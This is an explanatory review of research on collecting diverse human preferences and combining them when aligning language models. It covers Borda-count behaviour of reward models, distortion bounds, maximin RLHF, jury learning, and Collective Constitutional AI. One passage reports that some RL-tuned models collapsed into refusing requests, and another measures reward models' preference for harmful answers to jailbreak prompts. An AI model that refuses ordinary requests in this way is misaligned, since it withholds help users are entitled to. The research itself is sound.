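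General measures of diversity can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompts, and in one they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The rewordings greatly increased the variety of the answers as measured from their numerical representations, but raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 3.3 to about 4 at most, which could easily be chance. The researchers asked for originality rather than several answers at once, so this isn't a direct test of negatively correlated sampling. The result still suggests checking candidate sets for the particular contrast that matters, as Zhang and colleagues did.

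### Learning a value from wider sets

The next experiment tested whether wider candidate sets help a model learn a preference. Zhang and colleagues took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the responses. One had replies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote independently of each other, another had replies that Llama wrote together, and the third kept PRISM's original replies from 21 models. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the reply in each set that best expressed it.

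The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models, either by putting ten examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning. They then measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4o judged a steered model's answer to express the value better than the original model's, with 50% meaning no change. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO:

| Value to learn | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, replies written together |
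|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

When no reply in a set expresses the value more than the others, GPT-4o rates them as tied and the choice of winner is arbitrary, so the model being trained learns little. Using 21 models to write the replies helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but much less than having one model write the whole set.

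The fine-tuning methods raised win rates from near chance in most cases to about 70–90%, with a full range of 55% to 96%. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Putting examples in the prompt worked well only for self-expression. The reinforcement learning results are harder to compare because some models trained on the narrower sets collapsed into refusing requests, and the researchers had to use different penalties to prevent this.

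GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred responses in this experiment, and it also scored the results. Zhang and colleagues defend using the same judge for both because they were testing whether its preferences could be learned from each kind of candidate set. The design is sound for that purpose, even if the judge sometimes mislabels values. But GPT-4o applied one criterion throughout, while a person also cares about accuracy, length and tone, and may weigh them differently from one prompt to the next. The experiment shows that wider candidate sets make a value learnable, but not that people who hold the value would prefer the tuned model, or that the method works equally well for preferences outside these two dimensions.

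### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to collect people's choices, and released them as Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

| | Anthropic's HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
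| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Annotators held conversations of two to four turns and chose one of four responses at each turn. In the first turn, Llama wrote three of the responses together, and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns it wrote all four together. Choosing a favourite doesn't rank the other three responses, so each choice gives three training pairs, and the whole dataset contains about 700,000 pairs. Annotators were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. They also explained their choice for 44% of comparisons, which can help show whether they were reacting to a response's values or just to its length.

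These data are disaggregated, meaning each choice stays linked to the person who made it. Participants made a median of 67 comparisons each, which makes it easier to tell a stable preference from a careless click. Someone who picks the more traditional reply once may have liked its wording, but someone who does so on most prompts where one is available probably prefers traditional replies.

The annotators came from a data-labelling company and were less representative than the survey participants. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, 69% of the annotators in India were men, and everyone needed some English to follow the instructions. The researchers recruited more people to fill gaps, then selected a subset of 2,215 roughly balanced within each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't also balance it on education.

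### Several people on the same prompt

For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can see where people agree, which they can't do with HH or PRISM. If a population were evenly split between two responses, ten randomly chosen people would all pick the same one about 0.2% of the time. Ten people are therefore enough to tell near-unanimity from an even split, but too few to measure the split precisely, because six votes to four could easily come from a population that is evenly divided or one that leans two to one.

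Jiang and colleagues went further, collecting 25 judgements per item. They used only 50 prompts, but gathered 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 choices between pairs. People often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely on the responses people disagreed about most. This may be partly because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary more. But a reward model that has learned one standard of quality would do worse on such responses even without this imprecision.

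Collecting more judgements per prompt means covering fewer prompts if the total number of comparisons is fixed. With 10,000 comparisons, a researcher can show 10,000 prompts to one person each or 1,000 prompts to ten people each. One judgement per prompt makes sense if people mostly agree and the aim is to cover many topics. Several judgements per prompt are more useful if people may disagree, or if the researcher wants to test different rules for combining their votes.

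### Fixed and self-written prompts

Overlap of this kind requires fixed prompts that researchers choose in advance. When two people make different choices from the same four responses, the difference can't come from the question or the options. It may still come from inattention, but researchers can check for this by looking at each person's other choices.

Self-written prompts show what people want to ask about, and people may judge a response differently when they actually need it. But these prompts also make annotators harder to compare, because one person may have asked about religion and another about a work problem, and each will have seen different responses. To address this in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts with similar meanings, but people whose prompts were in the same group still saw different responses.

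Community Alignment has both types of prompt. Annotators started with fixed prompts and then wrote their own, following PRISM's suggestion to raise something important to them or related to their values. They also wrote every prompt after the opening turn, so even conversations that began identically soon diverged, and only the opening turns allow a direct comparison between people.

Llama generated 1,146 fixed prompts in English, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. The researchers favoured uses where their survey had found the most disagreement, such as writing help, recommendations and life advice, so these prompts probably overstate how much people disagree in everyday use. They also told Llama to avoid politics, misinformation, and physical, mental or emotional health. This excludes some of the subjects on which people's values differ most, and would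 probably have excluded the grieving user. To study how people prefer a chatbot to comfort them, researchers would have to use the prompts that annotators wrote themselves, for which two people rarely judged the same replies.

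## Combining conflicting preferences in one model

A representative pool and varied candidate sets give developers better evidence of what different people want. But training one reward model on all the choices and tuning one language model to its scores still requires a rule for combining conflicting preferences into a single ranking. Standard training contains such a rule, even if developers don't think about it.

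Suppose that 60% of users (the majority) and 40% (the minority) value three answers to a prompt as follows:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

For a grieving user, answer A might offer secular comfort, C religious comfort, and B some of each. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins with 60% and B gets no votes, even though B has the highest average value and is the only answer worth something to both groups.

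### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when its input leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing. They call the missing information hidden context. They proved that the reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response:

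$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

Here *m* is the number of responses, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of all choices between *y* and *y'* that go to *y*. The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry loss, which is lowest when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

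If everyone in the example always picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of its comparisons against B and against C, so its Borda count is 0.6. B wins 40% of the time against A and 60% against C, for a count of 0.5, and C's count is 0.4. The reward model therefore ranks A first, and tuning pushes the language model towards A.

The Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote when there are only two answers, but with more it also depends on where each person ranks each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it in effect replaces the value a person assigns to an answer with its percentile among all the values that person assigns. Both groups rank B in the middle, so B's score would be the same if it were worth only 0.1 to each of them.

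They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave them out, although the poorer students lose far more than the others gain. The reward model's ranking matches average value if people's values differ only by random noise that behaves the same way for every response, but it can go wrong when particular responses divide people.

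Annotators don't always choose the answer they value more, and their inconsistency carries some information about how much they care. Suppose a person picks one answer over another with probability σ(*k* × the difference in value), where a larger *k* means more consistent choices. With *k* = 5, the majority pick A over B 82% of the time, while the minority, who care more about this comparison, pick B 95% of the time. B's Borda count is now 0.560 and A's is 0.554, so B narrowly wins. If *k* rises above about 5.3, A wins again, so in this example more consistent annotators would lead to a worse answer on average.

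The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If choices were error-free and the minority claimed to prefer B to C, B would beat C every time, and B's Borda count would rise to 0.7, above A's 0.6. The minority would get an answer worth 0.6 to them instead of 0. The majority could retaliate by claiming to prefer C to B, which would put A first again.

### Scores with a spread

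As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the loss for a comparison is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_w) - \mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{s(y_w)^2 + s(y_l)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. In the example, an accurate distribution for A would put 60% of the probability on 1 and 40% on 0, while B's would lie entirely between 0.6 and 0.7. Developers could then tune the language model towards responses whose low-end scores are acceptable, which would favour B.

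The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH data, in which annotators had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They combined the two sets without labelling which criterion applied to each comparison. To measure the effect of the missing information, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that depended on the responses themselves. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but it fell to 0.53 on the combined data, which revealed the conflict between the two criteria.

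They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The two distributional models did worse when the researchers used their average scores (30.5% and 32.1%). When the researchers used the 1st percentile of each distribution instead, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness comparisons dropped from 68.2% to about 66%.

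The hidden context in this test was the labelling instruction, so the test is less informative about conflicts between people. A wide spread in a response's scores can show that people disagree about it, but not who is on which side. The loss also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so the model can't represent that the people who like A are the ones who dislike C.

### How far preference tuning can fall short

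Many people would say that the best answer is the one with the highest average value. If group *g* makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and gets value $u_g(y)$ from a response, this rule chooses the response that maximises

$$\sum_g w_g\, u_g(y)$$

To average people's preferences, developers need to know how strongly each person feels, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons can't always supply this, however many there are. Developers could ask for ratings instead, since a model trained on them by ordinary regression converges on the average rating. But two people who feel equally strongly may give different ratings, such as 80 and 60.

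Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far preference tuning can fall short of the best achievable average value. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, for the population on which it does worst. A method with a distortion of 1 would always achieve the best average. In the three-answer example, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.66/0.60, or 1.1.

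They construct a population to show that some distortion is unavoidable. A prompt has many possible answers, one of them special. About 20% of people value the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With *k* = 5, people in the first group almost always choose the special answer, while those in the second reject it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. These choices cancel out, so every pair of answers splits evenly in the pooled data. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is special, even though its average value is about 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08.

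Making the majority's preference even weaker brings the ratio up to the limit

$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

which is about 1.1 for *k* = 1, 2.5 for *k* = 5 and 5 for *k* = 10. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this. The limit rises with *k* because inconsistent choices are the only clue to how strongly people feel.

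Standard RLHF has a higher worst-case distortion than this limit. If training does not restrict how far the language model moves from its starting point, the distortion is at most $D(k)^2$, or 6.4 for *k* = 5. With the usual penalty for moving away, the distortion can grow exponentially with *k*. The same results hold for DPO, which Gölz and colleagues treat as equivalent to RLHF.

Suppose that 97% of people value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Suppose too that the starting model almost never writes Z, and gives X and Y equally often. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the reward model mainly learns how often X and Y beat it. With *k* = 5, Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X only 3.2%, because the 3% choose Y so reliably. The reward model therefore ranks Y above X. The penalty prevents a large shift to Z, so tuning moves the language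 model towards Y, even though Y has an average value of only 0.03, compared with 0.19 for X.

This failure requires comparisons that often include responses the model rarely writes. For comparisons drawn from the model's own typical output, Gölz and colleagues have proved only a milder lower bound. The failure could matter for negatively correlated sampling, which is designed to show people unusual responses.

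Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to using a single score, looks for a mix of responses that would win at least half its comparisons against any other mix within the permitted distance from the starting model. (Without the distance limit, voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.) Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds *D*(*k*), with or without the limit. But this is a worst-case guarantee, and an ordinary reward model can still do better in a particular case. In the three-answer example with *k* = 5, A narrowly beats B and clearly beats C, so Nash learning would choose A, while an ordinary reward model would choose B, which has the higher average value.

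### Judging rules by axioms

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, also judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that a good rule should meet. For example, many think that an option that beats every other option head-to-head should win. The Borda count violates this condition in the three-answer example when *k* = 5, because A beats both alternatives but B wins. But B has a higher average value than A, so the violation isn't obviously a flaw.

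A weaker condition, the Condorcet loser criterion, is that an option that loses to every other option shouldn't win. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both satisfy it. But Gölz and colleagues show that any rule that satisfies it must sometimes reject the answer with the highest average value, even with several comparisons from each person. If the majority in the example with the special answer cared very slightly more, that answer would lose every head-to-head comparison and still have more than twice the average value of the others.

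No rule for combining preferences does best on every measure, so choosing one involves a value judgement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) credit this view to Vincent Conitzer and colleagues (2024), who argue that social choice should guide how developers handle diverse feedback.

### Putting the worst-off group first

The maximin rule looks for the policy that gives the worst-off group as much as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply it to language models with the objective

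$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_g$ is a reward model for group *g*. If developers don't know who belongs to which group, they choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They assign every annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle. During tuning, they check at each step which group is worst off and adjust the language model towards that group's reward.

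Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times as large. They then tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the original model's. With one pair of groups, the maximin model won 57.5% of comparisons by the larger group's standard and 60.0% by the smaller group's. A model tuned on a single reward from a ten-to-one mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, and real annotators are unlikely to divide so clearly into two groups.

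Maximin also requires a common zero point for judging who is worst off, which comparisons can't reveal. Adding 1 to all of the minority's values in the three-answer example would leave every choice the same, because only differences in value affect choices. But A would then be worth 1 to both groups, and maximin would select A instead of B. Developers therefore have to assume the zero point or measure it in some other way.

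Critics can object that maximin gives small or extreme groups too much weight. In the original example, B is the best single answer for the worse-off group. A model that can vary its answers serves that group better by giving B about 91% of the time and C about 9%, which is worth 0.64 to both groups. These percentages don't depend on the groups' sizes. If the majority made up 99% of users, always giving A would have an average value of 0.99, but the maximin mix would still average 0.64. If B were unavailable, the model would give A and C equally often, and 99% of users would get a worthless answer half the time for the sake of the other 1%. These figures ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A group could also gain influence by exaggerating how badly the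 model serves it.

One reply is that maximin gives the minority its favourite answer, C, only about one time in eleven when B is available. The experiments also suggest that protecting a minority can take little away from the larger group, which did about as well under maximin as under a single reward. But some of those preferences were easy to combine. In a smaller test, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. The Pell Grant example also doesn't show that maximin is needed, because maximising average value would have protected the poorer students too.

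Developers can limit a small group's influence by combining the two rules, giving some weight to average value and the rest to the worst-off group. In the version with a 99% majority and only A and B to choose from, B would win once the worst-off group's value had about a third of the weight. Developers could also ignore groups below a certain size, though this would leave the smallest minorities unprotected. Organisers of public consultations face a similar problem when they look for statements that every opinion group supports, an approach known as group-aware consensus.

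### A jury of modelled annotators

Another approach is to decide openly how much each group counts. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, did this for a system that detects toxic comments. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the system then decides who should sit on a jury, for instance six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, averages their predicted ratings, and takes the median of the averages:

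$$\hat{y}(x) = \operatorname{median}_{t=1,\dots,N}\left(\frac{1}{|J_t|}\sum_{j \in J_t} f_j(x)\right)$$

Here $J_t$ is the jury in draw *t* and $f_j(x)$ is juror *j*'s predicted rating. The jury's make-up can change with the subject, for example by giving religious people more seats for comments about religion. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

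Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a system that predicts how jurors would rate a comment. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the people who labelled a large toxicity dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary model's on 14% of comments. The system's average error in predicting jurors' ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged labels.

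The same method could combine preferences for chatbot responses if developers could predict each person's ratings. In the three-answer example, A would win if the majority had nine or more of the twelve seats, B would win if it had five to seven, and C would win if it had four or fewer. With eight, A and B would tie. The method makes the judgement about weights visible but doesn't determine what the weights should be, and the jurors have no say in the verdicts that the model predicts for them.

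| Rule | Winner in the three-answer example | What developers need to know about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | A | Each person's favourite |
| Borda count (ordinary reward model) | A, if choices are error-free | Nothing beyond their pooled choices |
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | A, if choices are error-free | Nothing beyond their pooled choices |
| Highest average value | B | How strongly they feel, on a common scale |
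| Maximin | B, or mostly B | Their groups, and how well off each group is |
| Jury | Depends on the seats | Each person's predicted ratings and relevant traits |

### Rater groups, scales and disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how such choices affect trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five responses that a model without safety training had written to gender-related prompts. Participants rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses.

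Raters gave different scores to the same response in 85% of cases, counting even one-point differences. On average, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People in the same group also disagreed a lot, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on one demographic group's ratings therefore still merges conflicting views.

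The researchers fine-tuned seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the data, and used GPT-4o mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on white participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

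The handling of disagreement made a larger difference:

| Treatment of several ratings for one response | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use only one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that keeping it makes models safer. The amount of data may explain part of this result, though. Each participant gave five toxicity ratings. Keeping them all gives 5,475, merging them leaves at most 1,761, and requiring unanimity leaves far fewer. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping everything, so the result is stronger evidence against majority voting than for keeping every rating. Lower toxicity according to GPT-4o mini is also only one standard of quality, and it doesn't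 show whether people with minority views would find the resulting model better.

More detailed ratings also helped. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two, which fits the earlier point that information about strength of feeling is valuable. The researchers also used DPO and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO to optimise both toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. The choice of training method had a bigger effect than any of the demographic contrasts, although another GRPO set-up might have done better.

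### When several answers are acceptable

People sometimes have no strong objection to any of the options, and a forced choice hides this. Chua and colleagues give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A system that keeps only the most popular answer drops a date that is still historically meaningful.

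In a study by Chua and colleagues, 20 Malaysians judged chatbot responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people. Individual participants accepted more than one response to a prompt 70% of the time. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the top response discards alternatives with majority support, which they call hidden consensus.

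The 79% figure mostly reflects how easily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if each decision had been independent and random with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure therefore can't show that each response appealed to people with a different cultural outlook. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, at least in individual cases. On a question about speaking Malay in a private company, for instance, the most popular response gave practical corporate advice, but two people also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and workplace norms.

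The researchers didn't train a reward model, and a trained one wouldn't necessarily discard the runner-up. If two responses were equally popular, it would learn similar scores for them, and the tuned model could keep producing both. The runner-up is lost when tuning amplifies a small difference in scores until the model gives nearly the same answer every time, or when the feedback format doesn't let people say that both responses are fine.

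### The case for releasing separate labels

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that dataset builders should publish each annotator's labels rather than only a merged result. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error, though separating real disagreement from error is difficult. A reward model trained on merged labels may learn to favour one response as strongly when annotators are split as when they agree.

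The main practical argument for keeping each person's labels separate is that developers can still merge them later, but can't undo a merge. A developer who has only majority votes can't calculate an average, form groups from people's choices or model a jury. Merging also hides patterns in each person's choices. In the example where every pair of answers splits evenly, the pooled data look like coin tosses. But if each person had made ten comparisons that included the special answer, most people in the 20% would have chosen it every time, and almost nobody else would have.

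Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving disagreement costs more because it requires several judgements of the same item. Where those judgements already exist, publishing them requires no new annotation. The HelpSteer2 team collected scores from five annotators but at first released only the averages. They later added the individual ratings.

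## Turning public views into rules for a model

In the methods described so far, people influence a model by choosing between its responses. Developers can also ask people what a good response should be like, turn the answers into written rules, and have a model apply them during training. Someone still has to combine conflicting views, but people now disagree about sentences such as "AI should not give advice", which anyone can read and argue with.

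### How one rule labels many responses

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training a model on written rules. The constitution is a list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle drawn at random from the list. Developers train the reward model on these choices instead of human preference comparisons, then run reinforcement learning as usual.

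A human comparison covers one pair of responses, whereas a rule can cover any number. If developers want another 100,000 comparisons, a model can make them by applying the existing rules, without anyone voting again. Voting on a rule is also quicker than comparing responses, because people read one sentence instead of several paragraphs.

Anthropic's constitution replaced human comparisons only in training its models to be harmless. Anthropic still used human comparisons to make them helpful. Another drawback is that the people who vote on a rule never see the responses it will be used to label, so its meaning in practice depends on how the judging model applies it.

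### A thousand Americans write a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology, asked members of the American public to draft a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the drafting process and the results of training a model on that constitution.

They recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam.

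Participants used Polis, an online consultation tool. People write short statements about a question and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements, but they can't reply to one another. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, since pilot participants without any had been confused about what to write. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which doesn't match their totals.)

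The researchers then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275. They saved some statements by rewording them, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything.

### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues looked for those that people with different outlooks agreed on. Polis reduces each person's voting record to a position on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and an algorithm then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, which is more than the number of participants, so the proportions below are approximate.)

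The group-aware consensus (GAC) of a statement *s* is the product of the groups' agreement rates:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here *G* is the set of opinion groups, and *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* votes "agree". The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group has no members who agree.

The researchers also needed a cut-off. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models, which they call the Standard constitution. They then took the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. These hypothetical statements show how it works:

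| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | GAC | All participants who agree | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 0.665 | 86% | No |
| 86% | 86% | 0.740 | 86% | Yes |
| 100% | 72% | 0.720 | 90% | No |
| 80% | 95% | 0.760 | 85% | Yes |

A statement failed if less than 72.3% of either group's votes were "agree", whatever the other group thought. The formula ignores group size, so a group of 20 people could have blocked a statement in the same way. A "pass" also lowers the score as much as a "disagree". If 84% of each group agree and the rest pass, the score is 0.706 and the statement fails, although nobody disagrees with it.

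The same cut-off would be stricter with more groups. If agreement is equal across groups, two groups each need 85% agreement to reach 0.723, while three each need 90%. An organisation that used the same cut-off in another consultation could therefore set quite a different standard.

Group-aware consensus protects only the groups that the clustering finds. Suppose one in ten people in each of the two opinion groups is blind, and every blind person opposes a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and go into the constitution. Huang and colleagues couldn't check for this because they decided, for privacy and ethical reasons, not to break the votes down by demographic group.

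Chance probably determined which side of the cut-off some statements fell on. Even if all the votes were on the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 139 votes on average, only 49 of them from the smaller group. With that many votes, the score of a statement with 85% agreement in both groups would have a margin of error of about 0.1. Half of the statements scored above 0.70, so the cut-off fell near the middle of the range.

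Most statements had broad support. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so an even split scores 1. The median was 0.25, which is the score when, for example, 80% agree, 5% disagree and 15% pass. The researchers see this as evidence of common ground on how chatbots should behave. However, people can easily agree that an AI should be kind, and the researchers acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

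Some statements were left out because the groups disagreed on them. One asked for an AI that puts the common good above individual rights, and another asked for one that puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out is a sensible way to avoid imposing one side's view, but the model still has to handle prompts where the two values conflict, without guidance from the public.

### From "should not" to "least"

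Three people independently merged statements that expressed the same idea and settled their differences by consensus. Merging affects training because an idea that appears in several principles gets more weight. For example, the word "harmless" appears six times in the Standard constitution. The final Public constitution has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the Standard one. If each Public principle were drawn equally often, one about threats to humanity and one about good manners would each be used in about one comparison in 75.

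The researchers also reworded each statement to fit Constitutional AI, changing as little as possible. Even so, the format turns a limit into something to maximise. A person who wants an AI not to be scary may be satisfied with any ordinary answer, but the resulting principle is "Choose the response that is least scary." Other principles are very vague. The judging model had to choose the response that was "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient", without definitions of these terms.

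Huang and colleagues estimate that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. The Public constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often describes desirable behaviour than behaviour to avoid.

Some of the overlap may come from the seed statements. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear almost word for word in the Public constitution, some merged with participants' own statements, and the researchers had adapted five of these nine from the Standard constitution. The researchers think the seeds probably made little difference, because there were so many other statements. Participants could also vote seeds down, and the final list includes neither obedience to the user nor support for democracy, both of which were seeds.

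### Two models with different constitutions

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seed. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the principles.

| | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
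| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness" or "harmlessness" rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings in the last two rows use the Elo system from chess, and come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. Huang and colleagues label the last row "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, and then interpret it as showing that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. The Standard model did slightly better if the score measures harmlessness, as most of the text suggests, but the Public model did if it measures harmfulness. The 22-point gap is small either way, since it means that one model would win about 53% of comparisons.

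The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social bias. It includes questions that don't give enough information for an answer, and measures whether the model relies on stereotypes. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested. Its improvement on disability was comparatively large, perhaps because the public emphasised accessibility.

Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion survey questions with those of American political groups. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the model declining to give an opinion more often. The same tendency could have improved its results on BBQ, since the best answer to an underspecified question is that there isn't enough information.

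The model trained on the public's rules reflects public opinion less well, perhaps because the Public constitution includes several principles about impartiality. People can want a chatbot to stay out of politics without wanting it to share their own political views.

The models' answers to individual prompts also differed, sometimes in ways the voters would probably have welcomed. When a user asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model answered no and gave evidence, while the Standard model answered that it had no view.

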